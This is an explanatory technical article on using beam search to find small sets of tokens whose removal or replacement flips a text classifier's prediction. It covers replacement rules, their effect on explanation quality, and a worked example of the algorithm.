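# Beam search for small sets of influential tokens in text classifiers, and what the search costs

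## What the search looks for and how beam search works

A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into classes: film reviews into positive and negative, emails into spam and not spam, web pages into safe and unsafe for advertisers. Most current classifiers are neural networks, and nobody can tell why they made a decision by reading their weights. One way to find out is to change the text and check the output. If removing a few particular words changes the class, the decision depended on those words. Beam search looks for such words when there are too many combinations to try them all. It builds combinations one word at a time and, after each addition, keeps only a fixed number of the most promising.

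A classifier is a function $f$ that takes a text $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ of $n$ tokens and returns a probability for each class. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and it is the unit that the search perturbs. The predicted class $\hat{y}$ is the one with the highest probability. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021) gives the example of a review reading "the year's best and most unpredictable comedy", for which a classifier returns a probability of 0.91 for "positive". A model evaluation is one run of the classifier on one version of the text, and the cost of a search is the number of model evaluations it needs. The basic search uses only the probabilities the classifier returns, not its weights or gradients.

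Perturbing a token removes its information from the text. The replacement rule determines whether the token is deleted, hidden by blocking its attention entry, or replaced with a mask token or another word. Below, $x_{-S}$ is the text with the tokens in a set $S$ perturbed, and $x_S$ is the text with every token outside $S$ perturbed.

### Flip sets and sufficient sets

A flip set is a set of tokens whose perturbation changes the predicted class:

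$$\arg\max_y f(x_{-S})_y \neq \hat{y}$$

A sufficient set keeps the predicted class when it stays fixed and all the other tokens are perturbed:

$$\arg\max_y f(x_S)_y = \hat{y}$$

*Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications* (Martens and Provost) defines the flip set for documents as a set of words whose removal changes the class. *What made you do this?* (Carter, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) defines the sufficient set as one that is enough to keep the class when everything outside it is masked.

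A text's smallest sufficient set is smaller than its smallest flip set when any one of several tokens is enough for the predicted class, and larger when the class depends on several tokens together. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (Zhou and Shah, 2022) uses the example review "This movie is great, superb and beautiful". Suppose a classifier outputs "positive" whenever at least one of the three adjectives is present. Each adjective alone is then a sufficient set, but flipping the class requires removing all three. Now suppose a classifier outputs "positive" for "The film is not bad" only when both "not" and "bad" are present. Removing either word flips the class, so each is a flip set on its own, but a sufficient set needs both.

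If both definitions use the same replacement rule, $S$ is a sufficient set exactly when the rest of the text is not a flip set. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, describe a stronger link from the logic-based literature. There, a minimal sufficient set shares at least one token with every minimal flip set, and would no longer do so if any of its tokens were dropped. The same holds with the two kinds of set swapped. Carter and colleagues show a beer review with three sufficient sets for a positive prediction about aroma, no two of which share a word. If the link carries over to masking, any flip set for that review has at least three tokens. The link may not carry over, because on some classifiers removing further words undoes a flip.

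There is a catch in the word "sufficient". Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, require a sufficient set to hold the class whatever values the other inputs take, whereas a flip set needs only one set of new values that changes the class. So one model evaluation is enough to prove a flip set, provided that the perturbed text counts as a legitimate input. A set that keeps the class under one replacement rule has passed one test out of a very large number. (These literatures also have their own names. Flip sets appear as contrastive reasons, contrastive explanations or, in *Counterfactual explanation algorithms for behavioral and textual data*, counterfactual explanations; sufficient sets appear as sufficient reasons or abductive explanations.)

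The whole text is always a sufficient set, but an uninformative one, so the search looks for small sets. "Small" has two meanings. A minimum set has the property sought, and no smaller set has it. A minimal set has the property, but none of its proper subsets does. Every minimum set is therefore minimal, but a minimal set may not be minimum. For example, suppose a classifier outputs "positive" if a text contains "superb", or if it contains both "not" and "bad". In the review "Not bad, and the ending is superb", {superb} is a minimum sufficient set. The set {not, bad} is minimal because neither word is enough without the other, but it is not minimum because {superb} is smaller.

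A minimal sufficient set is easier to find than a minimum one. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), when a solver can reason about the classifier as a mathematical model, finding a minimal set takes a number of checks that grows linearly with the number of inputs, while finding a minimum set requires a harder optimisation. Bassan and colleagues report that, for neural networks, finding a minimum flip set is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case in reasonable time, and that finding a minimum sufficient set belongs to a class that theorists believe is harder still. In practice, researchers therefore settle for small sets that they hope are close to the minimum.

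Some decisions have no informative set. If the classifier assigns a text to the same class even after every token is removed, that class is a kind of default. The empty set is then already sufficient, and there may be no flip set. Carter and colleagues' method returns nothing in such cases. Martens and Provost avoid them by explaining only why a document was assigned to the class of interest, such as "adult content", and not to the default class.

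### Why scores for single tokens miss combinations

The simplest alternative to a search is to give each token a score. The leave-one-out score, also called occlusion, is the fall in the predicted class's probability when one token is removed and the others stay:

$$f(x)_{\hat{y}} - f(x_{-\{i\}})_{\hat{y}}$$

*Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (Li, Monroe and Jurafsky, 2016) used a similar measure, the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label after erasing a word.

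This score fails on the review with three adjectives. Removing "great" may hardly change the probability, because "superb" and "beautiful" provide the same evidence. The same is true of removing either of the other two. All three adjectives then score near zero, and a reader would conclude that they don't matter, even though the whole decision rests on them.

This is common. Zhou and Shah tested a RoBERTa model, a neural language model fine-tuned to classify sentiment, on film-review sentences that average 19 words. Removing the word with the highest leave-one-out score flipped the class in 26.4% of sentences. With two classes, if removing that word doesn't flip the class, removing any other single word won't either, so in nearly three quarters of the sentences every flip set has at least two words. Removing words in order of leave-one-out score flipped the class after 40.6% of the words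 were removed, on average. With an order from beam search, the average was 25.2%, even though that search optimised measures other than the number of removals.

LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), partly accounts for combinations of words. It deletes random selections of words, runs the classifier on each resulting text, and fits a linear model to the outputs, giving more weight to texts close to the original. The model's coefficients are the words' scores. Because many of the sampled texts lack several words at once, each of the three adjectives can get some credit. In Zhou and Shah's test, removing words in LIME's order flipped the class after 28.1% of the words, not far behind beam search. But a linear model gives each word one fixed weight, so it can't represent that "beautiful" matters only once "great" and "superb" are gone. Ribeiro and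 colleagues also warn that a strongly non-linear classifier may have no faithful linear explanation, even for texts close to the original.

Two measures for judging such rankings will come up often. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of texts with human-marked evidence, proposed both. Comprehensiveness is how far the predicted class's probability falls when the tokens ranked most important are removed; higher is better. If $R$ is the set of those tokens, it equals

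$$f(x)_{\hat{y}} - f(x_{-R})_{\hat{y}}$$

Sufficiency is how far the probability falls when only those tokens are kept; lower is better. It equals

$$f(x)_{\hat{y}} - f(x_R)_{\hat{y}}$$

Researchers usually average over several sizes of $R$, but the sizes differ between papers. Zhou and Shah average over every size from zero to the full text. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, keep 5, 10, 20 and 50% of the tokens for sufficiency and remove the same shares for comprehensiveness. Values from the two papers are therefore not comparable.

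Sufficiency is also easy to confuse with being a sufficient set. Suppose that keeping only $R$ lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.99 to 0.51 in a two-class problem. $R$ is a sufficient set because the predicted class is still "positive", but its sufficiency is 0.48, which is poor.

### Exhaustive, greedy and beam search

Exhaustive search tests every token, then every pair, then every set of three, up to a given size. The first flip set it finds is a minimum set, because every smaller set has already failed. A text of 100 tokens has 4,950 pairs but about 3.9 million sets of four. Martens and Provost thought exhaustive search was practical for search queries and Twitter posts but not for ordinary documents.

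Greedy search first perturbs whichever token lowers the predicted class's probability most, leaves it perturbed, then looks for the best second token given the first, and so on. This is enough for some classifiers. Martens and Provost proved that with a linear model and two classes, removing words in order of their contribution to the score gives a minimum flip set. The proof depends on each word's contribution staying the same whatever else is in the text. In a neural network, the contributions change with the rest of the text, so the best first token may belong to no small flip set, and greedy search never reverses a choice.

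Beam search builds sets one token at a time and keeps the best $B$ sets after each step, where $B$ is the beam width. At each step, it extends every kept set by each token not yet in it and runs the classifier to score the new sets. It stops when it finds a flip set or reaches the largest size allowed. Beam search is the same as greedy search when $B = 1$, and the same as exhaustive search when $B$ is large enough to keep every set.

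Suppose a text has exactly one flip set of two tokens. Beam search finds it if either token ranks among the best $B$ after the first step, since the second step then tries every partner. If neither does, because each has little effect on its own, the search drops both and misses the pair. To find a larger flip set, the search must keep at least one subset of it at every smaller size. Beam search can therefore return a larger flip set than necessary, or miss every flip set in a text that has some, so finding none is only weak evidence that none exists.

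Martens and Provost use a related method, best-first search, which always extends the most promising partial set, whatever its size, and keeps the others on a list in case they look better later. Beam search discards the sets outside its beam, which keeps its memory use bounded.

The same procedure can look for sufficient sets by starting with every token perturbed and restoring tokens one at a time. Carter and colleagues preferred to start from the full text and repeatedly mask the token whose loss lowers the score least. They argued that this accounts for interactions between tokens better than greedily building a set from nothing, because each test includes all the tokens not yet masked. A wider beam makes a token that does little alone more likely to survive until its partner is added, which reduces the problem with greedy building but does not remove it.

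Beam search comes from speech recognition and is much older than neural text classifiers. A speech recognition program has to find the most plausible sequence of words behind a recording, and the number of possible sequences grows rapidly with the recording's length. *The Harpy Speech Recognition System* (Lowerre, 1976) describes a program, Harpy, that followed only the best candidates at each point. The Computer History Museum's *Audrey, Alexa, Hal, and More* reports that Harpy met a challenge from the US defence research agency DARPA to recognise 1,000 words by 1976. The procedure was first called the "locus model", but the name "beam search" had caught on by 1977. Researchers later used it in machine translation, where the number of possible sequences poses much the same problem.

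### Who runs such searches

Martens and Provost worked with data from a firm that kept advertisements off unsuitable web pages. A customer might want to know why the system had blocked a page, a manager had to approve the model before it went into use, and the developers had to fix its mistakes. One explanation was a set of words whose removal changed a page's classification from "adult" to "non-adult". The set included "welcome", which looked like an error until they noticed that adult sites often open with a welcome message and a request to confirm the visitor's age. Other explanations revealed mislabeled pages in the data. A list of the model's most heavily weighted words could not replace these explanations, because it needed more than 2,000 words to explain even half of the pages.

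Explanations can also reveal spurious cues, which are words that correlate with a class in the training data but have nothing to do with the class itself. The standard example comes from LIME rather than a set search. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that distinguished newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy, and found that it relied on "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training texts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

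For debugging, Li and colleagues looked at words whose erasure improved the prediction. One was "bonehead" in "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer", where a word that is usually an insult is used as praise. They also used reinforcement learning to train a system to change the decision by erasing as few words as possible, which is another way to search for a minimum flip set.

People usually audit a decision after it has been made. Madsen and colleagues stress that accountability requires someone to explain the particular output when a model has caused harm, and European data protection law has moved towards a right to such explanations. Zhou and Shah recommend beam search for debugging and auditing, but they also cite studies that cast doubt on whether explanations help people spot spurious correlations, check fairness or make better decisions.

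Another way to look for a flip is to have a large language model write the edit. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), a model classifies a paragraph, tries to write a minimal edit that reverses its answer, and then classifies the edited paragraph. The edit may swap words as well as delete them, and it isn't guaranteed to be the smallest that would work. The last step is an ordinary model evaluation, which shows whether the edit flips the class.

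## Choosing how a token is removed or replaced

A set of tokens can be a flip set under one replacement rule and not under another. For example, deleting "not" from the review "The film is not bad" leaves "The film is bad", and the classifier will probably switch to "negative". Replacing "not" with a mask token leaves a gap before "bad" that could stand for "very" or "not", so either class would be reasonable. Readers therefore can't learn much from a search result unless they know which rule produced it.

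### Six replacement rules

Each rule makes a model evaluation answer a different question.

| Rule | Question answered | Text length | Positions of the other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Which class does the text get without this token? | One token shorter | Later tokens move up by one |
| Mask token | Which class does it get with an "unknown word" marker here? | Unchanged | Unchanged |
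| Blocked attention | Which class does it get if no other token can draw on this one? | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Zero vector | Which class does it get with zeros in place of this token's embedding? | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Averaging over fill-ins | Which class does it get on average over the words that could plausibly stand here? | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Substitution | Is there another word that changes the class if it stands here? | Unchanged if one token replaces one token | Unchanged in the same case |

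Deletion works with any classifier, even one that accepts only text. But it joins words that stood apart, as in the example above, which can give the text a new meaning. It can also change the remaining tokens, because the tokenizer has to run again on the shortened text. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) blocks attention instead, because deletion can change the remaining tokens and shifts their positions.

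The mask token suits models such as BERT and RoBERTa, which are pretrained to predict masked words. But pretraining masks only 12 or 15% of the tokens, whereas a search may mask nearly all of them. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, add that a model is likely to lose what it learned about the mask token while it is trained to classify unmasked texts.

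At each layer of these networks, a token's representation takes in a weighted mixture of the other tokens' representations, and the weights are called attention. Hase and colleagues introduced blocked attention, which sets the weights on the perturbed tokens to zero and rescales the rest to sum to one. Unlike deletion, this rule keeps the remaining tokens' original position numbers. It needs access to the model's attention mask, which a commercial interface may not offer.

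A zero vector corresponds to no word, and the network may treat it as evidence rather than as a neutral input. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) compares this to covering part of an image with a black or grey patch, where the model can react to the patch itself. A softer method zeroes embeddings at random, more often for tokens with low importance scores, but *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) warns that it may compare scoring methods unfairly. It is also of little use in a set search, because each token is either in the set or not.

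Averaging over fill-ins uses a language model to guess the missing words. If $q(z \mid x_{-S})$ is the probability that the language model gives to a completed text $z$, the averaged probability of class $y$ is

$$\sum_z q(z \mid x_{-S})\, f(z)_y$$

The sum over possible completions has too many terms to compute, so Hase and colleagues sampled ten completions, which still made this rule more than ten times slower than the others. The rule measures what a token adds to what the context already implies. If the search removes "beautiful" from "great, superb and beautiful", most of the completions will also be words of praise, so the classifier's output will barely change.

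### How much each rule disturbs a classifier

Hase and colleagues compared the first five rules on two datasets. SNLI contains pairs of sentences, labelled by whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. SST-2 contains sentences from film reviews. For each dataset, they trained ten BERT and ten RoBERTa models with different random seeds, then removed 20, 50 or 80% of the tokens at random and measured the fall in accuracy. Some fall is inevitable because removing tokens also removes evidence. But the share removed was the same under every rule, so differences between rules should reflect how much the perturbed texts differ from the model's training data.

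The mask token and blocked attention did the least damage. On SNLI, the better of the two beat the best of the other rules by up to 1.61 points with BERT and up to 5.48 points with RoBERTa. On SST-2, deletion was up to 4.72 points worse than blocked attention with RoBERTa, and the zero vector was up to 10.45 points worse than the mask token with BERT.

Averaging over fill-ins was regularly more than 10 points behind the best rule, which is surprising because it is the only one of the five rules that gives the classifier natural text. Part of the gap probably comes from a difference in procedure. For the other rules, Hase and colleagues drew ten random removals per text and took the majority class, but for this one they were limited to a single removal. A vote over ten partial versions of a text can recover evidence that a single version misses.

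For a classifier without special training, they recommend the mask token or blocked attention. That is sound advice for BERT (2018) and RoBERTa (2019), but it doesn't carry over directly to today's large language models.

### Why unfamiliar texts are a problem

Hase and colleagues argue that when replacing tokens lowers the probability a particular trained model assigns, the replacement is clearly the cause. They don't think it is enough to object, as people often do, that nobody can tell whether the probability fell because information was missing or because the text looked strange. A model that had seen such texts in training, they argue, would be a different model.

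Hase and colleagues' own objection is about what people take an explanation to mean. A reader told that a word was "important" expects to learn what the model picked up from its training data. But on texts unlike any in that data, the model's output depends heavily on things the reader doesn't have in mind, such as the random numbers that set the network's initial weights. They call explanations based on such texts "socially misaligned", a term from earlier work on explanations that convey a different kind of information from the kind people expect.

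Their example is a BERT model trained to classify single words from a sentiment dictionary. Masking the word leaves only a mask token, which never occurred in that training. Suppose two copies of the model, trained with different seeds, both give "superb" a probability of 0.98 for "positive". For the mask token alone, the first copy happens to give 0.90 and the second 0.20. The leave-one-out score of "superb" is then 0.08 in the first copy and 0.78 in the second, and {superb} is a flip set only in the second. The copies can differ in this way even if they learned the same thing about the word.

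The choice of how to remove or replace tokens matters more for sufficient sets than for flip sets, because testing a small sufficient set means perturbing almost all of the text, while testing a small flip set leaves most of it intact.

### Training the classifier on perturbed texts

Hase and colleagues propose training the classifier on texts with removed or replaced tokens, so that such texts resemble its training data. For each text in a training batch, they add a copy with the same label but only a random 5, 10, 20 or 50% of the tokens. The label may no longer fit the remaining tokens, but they argue that a well-trained model will learn to give each class the probability that the remaining evidence supports.

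They tested this with BERT on SNLI, for every rule except averaging over fill-ins, which required too much computation. Accuracy on perturbed texts rose by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between the rules almost disappeared. One gap of 2.23 points remained, between blocked attention and the zero vector with 80% of the tokens removed. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets. It fell by 1.2 points on MultiRC, a reading comprehension dataset, but did not fall on FEVER, where the task is to check claims against documents.

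The explanations then scored worse. With a search that tries random sets and keeps the best, comprehensiveness fell on every dataset, including from 55.8 to 31.6 points on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages. Sufficiency, where lower is better, rose from −1.5 to 15.4 on SNLI. Hase and colleagues think the earlier scores were inflated because it is easier to find some set that sends the probability to 0 or 1 when the texts are unfamiliar to the classifier. Beam search is susceptible to the same problem, since it keeps whatever lowers the probability most. A smaller flip set in an ordinary classifier therefore doesn't show that the classifier is easier to explain.

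Random removals still differ from those a search selects. Hase and colleagues briefly tried training on real explanations, but the full version could have needed up to 1,000 times as many model evaluations, and the explanations could change with every weight update.

Madsen and colleagues extended the idea to any number of masked tokens. They leave half of each batch unmasked and mask each text in the other half at a random rate between 0 and 100%. RoBERTa models trained this way lost no accuracy on 16 datasets, though they needed roughly twice as many passes through the training data. The experiments also suggest a quick test for any classifier, which is to mask every token and check that the model does at least as well as always guessing the most frequent class. Ordinary fine-tuned RoBERTa models failed this test, so their outputs on heavily masked texts are suspect.

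Training helps only someone who can train the classifier before it goes into use. If the classifier is already in use, training produces a second classifier, and the search explains that one instead of the original. *F-Fidelity* (2024), which fine-tunes the model on perturbed inputs to judge explanations, has the same limitation.

### Substitution, and a cap on how much may change

The other way to avoid strange texts is to replace tokens so that the text still reads naturally. *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (Ross, Marasović and Peters, 2021) describes a method that uses a second language model as an editor. MiCE first trains the editor to fill gaps in a text, given the text's class. To explain a decision, it masks the tokens to which the classifier's output is most sensitive, gives the editor the target class, and has it fill the gaps.

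The search for an edit runs in rounds, each of which tests four values between 0 and 55% for the share of tokens to mask. Binary search chooses these values, moving to a smaller share if an edit flips the prediction to the target class and to a larger one if none does. For each share, the editor writes 15 versions. A beam keeps the three versions with the highest probability of the target class, and the search stops after a flip or after three rounds. From the second round on, each round requires 3 × 4 × 15 = 180 texts from the editor and 180 model evaluations. An edit to a film review of about 230 tokens took 15 seconds on average.

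The editor may rewrite at most 55% of the tokens in one round. Without a limit, it could replace a favourable review with a hostile one, which would flip the class but explain nothing. Even below 55%, the editor sometimes filled the gaps poorly. An appendix to the preprint *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (2020) attributes this to the difference between masking up to 55% of a text and the 15% masked when the editor's underlying model was trained.

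MiCE flipped the classifier's prediction for every film review in the test, 99.2% of newsgroup posts and 91.5% of reading comprehension questions. Its edits changed an average of 17.3, 26.1 and 33.1% of the words, respectively. Ross and colleagues concede that these edits are not strictly minimal, since part of an edit might have been enough. They measured fluency by how well another language model could predict the text, and the edited texts were about as predictable as the originals. The main advantage is that the classifier receives the kind of text it was built for, so unnatural wording is unlikely to have caused the flip.

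Substitution can also expose cues that are missing from the text, which a search that only removes tokens cannot find. In the preprint's appendix, the researchers planted the phrase "It is interesting to note that" before the correct answer in 10% of the training texts for a reading comprehension model. The resulting model was as accurate as the normal one, at 84%, so the fault could not be detected from accuracy. But 17.2% of the MiCE edits contained part of the phrase.

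The drawback of replacing a token is that the new word may cause the flip, rather than the loss of the old one. In *A General Search-based Framework for Generating Textual Counterfactual Explanations*, Gilo and Markovitch (2024) give an example in which their search changed the class by turning "this beautifully animated epic is never dull" into "this beautifully animated epic is never entertaining". The new word creates a complaint that the original did not contain, so it would be wrong to conclude that the positive class had depended on "dull", especially when "beautifully" is in the same sentence.

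Both methods are built to find such words. Gilo and Markovitch draw replacements from a language model tuned on texts of the target class, from lists of words typical of that class, and from antonyms. In MiCE, the editor receives the target class as an instruction. When Ross and colleagues withheld the class in both training and editing, the average edit to a film review grew from 17.3% to 36.9% of the words. The size of an edit therefore depends on how well the editor finds words that favor the target class, and is not comparable with the size of a flip set found by removal.

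One more model evaluation can often show whether a flip came from removing the original token or from inserting its replacement. In a MiCE edit to a warm film review, changing the rating from "7/10" to "4/10" changed the class from positive to negative. Masking the rating would show whether losing "7/10" is enough to flip the class. If the class stays positive, the low score caused the flip, and the set {7/10} is not a flip set under removal. The edit would still show that the classifier gives a low rating more weight than the praise in the rest of the review.

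### Large language models as classifiers

Most large language models generate text from left to right and never learned a mask token, so the advice for BERT is not enough to choose a method for them. Recent papers use different methods. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* blocks attention, while *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* assigns each model a token to serve as a mask. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026), which covers six models, replaces tokens and warns that results are comparable only when the perturbations are identical.

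In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) make the most direct comparison between deleting and replacing tokens. They used seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters to classify sentiment, news topics and sentence pairs. For each text, they kept the 20% of tokens that an importance score ranked highest and either deleted the rest or replaced them with tokens from other texts in the dataset. They filtered out replacement tokens that would give away a class, so this is substitution without a target. The win rate is the share of 50 random token sets of the same size that preserved the prediction less well than the top-ranked set, so a ranking with a win rate of 50% is no better than chance.

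The choice between deletion and filling could reverse the result. For Llama 3.2 on sentence pairs, the tokens with the highest attention had a win rate of 86.4% under deletion and 42.6% under filling. For Qwen 2.5 on the same task, the two rates were almost identical, at 77.3% and 77.5%. Switching between deletion and filling moved 5 of the 28 combinations of model and dataset across Basu and Chakraborty's 55% threshold for positive evidence.

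The results also depended on text length. For short texts, deletion gave the higher rate in two thirds of cases, usually by a small margin. For long film reviews, filling gave the higher rate with most models, for example 91.8% against 71.3% with Llama 3.2. Basu and Chakraborty suggest that deleting most of a long review leaves a badly damaged text, whereas filling preserves its length.

Basu and Chakraborty also tried masking, but only with GPT-2, a model from 2019, on 100 film-review sentences. When they replaced tokens with an unknown-word token instead of deleting them, the win rate for attention fell from 59.8% to 12.9%. The highlighted tokens therefore did far worse than random ones, and Basu and Chakraborty attribute this to degenerate outputs. The models in the main comparison are also far smaller than the leading models of 2026. Because the experiment tested rankings with 80% of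 each text perturbed, it bears more on sufficient sets than on small flip sets.

They advise reporting results under at least two removal or replacement rules and treating disagreement between them as real uncertainty. This takes little compute for a flip set, because it only requires perturbing the same tokens under a second rule and running the classifier once more. A set that flips the class under both deletion and neutral filling is much less likely to owe its effect to the quirks of either rule.

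A second check is which direction the flips go. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, study classifiers' tendency to drift towards one class as more of the input is removed. They measure the drift by comparing how often the classifier predicts each class on full and on perturbed inputs. If a sentiment classifier drifts towards "negative", almost any large enough set of tokens will flip a positive review, whatever the tokens are, and negative reviews will seem to have no flip sets.

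Their correction leaves the model unchanged and adjusts its outputs. They replace $z$, the list of raw scores behind the class probabilities, with $Wz + b$, choosing $W$ and $b$ so that the class predicted for a perturbed text matches the original class as often as possible. Because the drift grows with the share of tokens removed, they recommend a separate correction for each share. On medical tasks, including exam questions answered by Llama 3.1, this reduced the drift, often as well as retraining did. In a set search, however, the correction may cancel some genuine class flips because it is fitted to preserve the original class. Any set found with corrected scores therefore needs to be tested on the uncorrected classifier.

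For an instruction-following model that accepts only text, Madsen and colleagues mention the further option of stating in the prompt that parts of the text may be redacted and putting a redaction marker in each gap. The search should not remove or replace tokens in the prompt itself. In datasets that pair a question with a document, Hase and colleagues never perturbed the question, because without it the input doesn't specify what the model should decide.

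## Running the search step by step

The user first chooses a replacement rule, the tokens the search may perturb, a beam width $B$ and a maximum set size $K$. The search then tests sets in order of increasing size and stops at the first size where one of them flips the class.

### The algorithm

1. Run the classifier on the original text $x$ and record the predicted class $\hat{y}$. This class stays the same throughout the search.
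2. Perturb each token on its own, run the classifier on each resulting text, and score each token by the probability left for $\hat{y}$. For any set $S$, this score is $f(x_{-S})_{\hat{y}}$, and lower is better.
3. If one or more tokens flip the class, return them and stop. Otherwise, keep the $B$ tokens with the lowest scores as the first beam.
4. Extend each set in the beam by each token not yet in it, and merge sets that contain the same tokens. Adding $b$ to $\{a\}$ gives the same set as adding $a$ to $\{b\}$.
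5. Run the classifier on the text for each new set, and score the set as in step 2.
6. If one or more of the new sets flip the class, return them and stop. If none does and the sets already have $K$ tokens, stop and report that the search found no flip set.
7. Otherwise, keep the $B$ sets with the lowest scores as the new beam and go back to step 4.

In step 5, the program should build each text from the original. Deleting the third token moves the sixth into fifth place, so deleting "token 5" from the shortened text would remove the original sixth token.

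The single-token scores can't replace the new evaluations in step 5, because a token's effect depends on which tokens have already been removed. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, repeatedly removed the least important word from the question "What company won free advertisement due to QuickBooks contest?" The word "advertisement" was the most important to their reading comprehension model after one removal and the least important after the second.

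Step 6 tests all the candidate sets of one size before it stops. Stopping at the first flip would save a few evaluations, but the answer would then depend on the order in which the program tested the sets. Testing them all also shows whether more than one set flips the prediction. Feng and colleagues used beam search to shorten texts as far as possible without changing the prediction, and often got several shortened versions of the same minimum length.

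The closest published procedure is in *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations* (Wang, Khosravi and Van den Broeck, 2021). It extends each of the best sets by each unused feature, pools the results without duplicates, and stops at a chosen size. However, it looks for sufficient sets and was tested on tabular data and images. The beam search in TextAttack, a software library for attacking text classifiers, has a default width of eight and no maximum set size. It runs until it finds a change that flips the prediction, has no changes left to try, or reaches its limit on model evaluations.

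### A worked example

This invented example uses a text of four tokens, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, and a classifier with two classes. The predicted class originally has a probability of 0.97, and the prediction flips when that probability falls below 0.5. The table shows greedy search, beam search with a width of two, and exhaustive search over sets of up to two tokens. "Kept" means the set enters the beam.

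| Tokens removed | Probability left | Greedy | Beam of two | Exhaustive to size two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.97 | tested | tested | tested |
| a | 0.80 | kept | kept | tested |
| b | 0.88 | tested | kept | tested |
| c | 0.90 | tested | tested | tested |
| d | 0.95 | tested | tested | tested |
| ab | 0.70 | kept | tested | tested |
| ac | 0.72 | tested | tested | tested |
| ad | 0.78 | tested | tested | tested |
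| bc | 0.40 | – | flips | flips |
| bd | 0.85 | – | tested | tested |
| cd | 0.88 | – | – | tested |
| abc | 0.30 | flips | – | – |
| abd | 0.66 | tested | – | – |
| Model evaluations | | 10 | 10 | 11 |

Greedy search keeps $a$, which lowers the probability most on its own, so it only tests pairs that contain $a$. The best of these, $ab$, leaves the probability at 0.70. Adding $c$ lowers it to 0.30, so greedy search returns $abc$.

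The beam of two also keeps $b$, the second-best token, so the search evaluates $bc$, which flips the class at 0.40. Removing $b$ alone lowers the probability by 0.09 and removing $c$ alone lowers it by 0.07, but removing both lowers it by 0.57. The single-token scores don't predict this interaction. Greedy search reaches it only after removing $a$, which is unnecessary. One more evaluation, of $abc$ without $a$, would show that the smaller set also flips the class.

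Both searches take ten evaluations. The wider beam uses more of them in the second step but avoids a third step, which greedy search needs because it missed the pair. Exhaustive search takes eleven evaluations because it also tests $cd$. The difference is only one evaluation here, but it grows quickly with the length of the text. Exhaustive search is also certain to find any flip set of two tokens, whereas the beam of two would have missed $cd$ if it had been the only one.

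### What to score

With two classes, the probability of the predicted class is all the search needs, and a flip means that it falls below 0.5. With more classes, that threshold is wrong. A class can lose at 0.45 if another has 0.50, and it can still win at 0.40 if its rivals share the rest. A better score is the margin over the runner-up:

$$m(S) = f(x_{-S})_{\hat{y}} - \max_{y \neq \hat{y}} f(x_{-S})_y$$

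The class flips exactly when the margin becomes negative. With two classes, the margin is 2p − 1, where p is the probability, so ranking the sets by margin or by probability gives the same order.

With three classes, ranking by probability and ranking by margin can give different orders. Suppose a classifier assigns a news story to "sport". Removing one pair of words leaves probabilities of 0.45 for sport, 0.44 for politics and 0.11 for business. Removing another pair leaves 0.42, 0.29 and 0.29. Removing the second pair lowers the probability of sport further, but removing the first brings the prediction closer to flipping, with a margin of 0.01 rather than 0.13. A narrow beam ranked by probability could drop the first pair when removing one more word would have flipped the prediction.

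TextAttack ranks texts by one minus the probability of the original class, however many classes there are, and separately checks whether another class has become the most probable. Its stopping test is therefore correct with many classes, but its beam may keep the wrong sets. A user can also set it to stop only when the original class's probability falls below a fixed level, which can be stricter or looser than requiring a flip, depending on the level.

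Some methods estimate the score instead of running the classifier on every candidate. *HotFlip* (2017) uses gradients to estimate the effect of each change and adds up the estimates along a sequence of changes. The same two changes can therefore get different scores depending on their order, whereas the classifier gives both orders the same score because the resulting text is the same. Estimates save a great deal of computation, but only running the classifier shows whether the class has flipped.

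If the output varies from run to run, as it does when a language model samples its answers, the label may flip even when the text hasn't changed. In *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026) therefore run each version of a prompt several times and compare an aggregate score with a threshold. In one case study, language models continued news headlines, and a classifier labelled each continuation as left, center or right. The score was the share of ten continuations labelled right, and a set of words counted as an explanation if masking those words brought the score below five in ten.

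Ten runs is a small sample for this test. If the true share of right-leaning continuations is 60% after a certain word is masked, ten runs will still give four or fewer about 17% of the time. In a headline of twelve such words, the search would report two false flips on average. Running the model again on the sets the search returns, with fresh samples, would expose most of them. For toxic output, which is much rarer, Goethals and colleagues used 100 runs.

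### Searching for sufficient sets

When the search builds a sufficient set by restoring tokens to a fully perturbed text, the score becomes $f(x_S)_{\hat{y}}$. Higher scores are now better, and the search stops when $\hat{y}$ is again the predicted class. The rest of the algorithm stays the same.

Wang and colleagues search in this direction and use averaging over fill-ins as their replacement rule. They run the search to the largest size and record the best set at each size to show what each extra feature adds. They also describe a version that looks for the simplest set above a fixed score, but say a good threshold can be hard to choose. The threshold can greatly change the size of the set. On a census dataset with 11 features, sets that guaranteed the same class whatever the other features were contained 39% of the features on average, while about 18% was enough to keep the class with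 an average probability of 95%.

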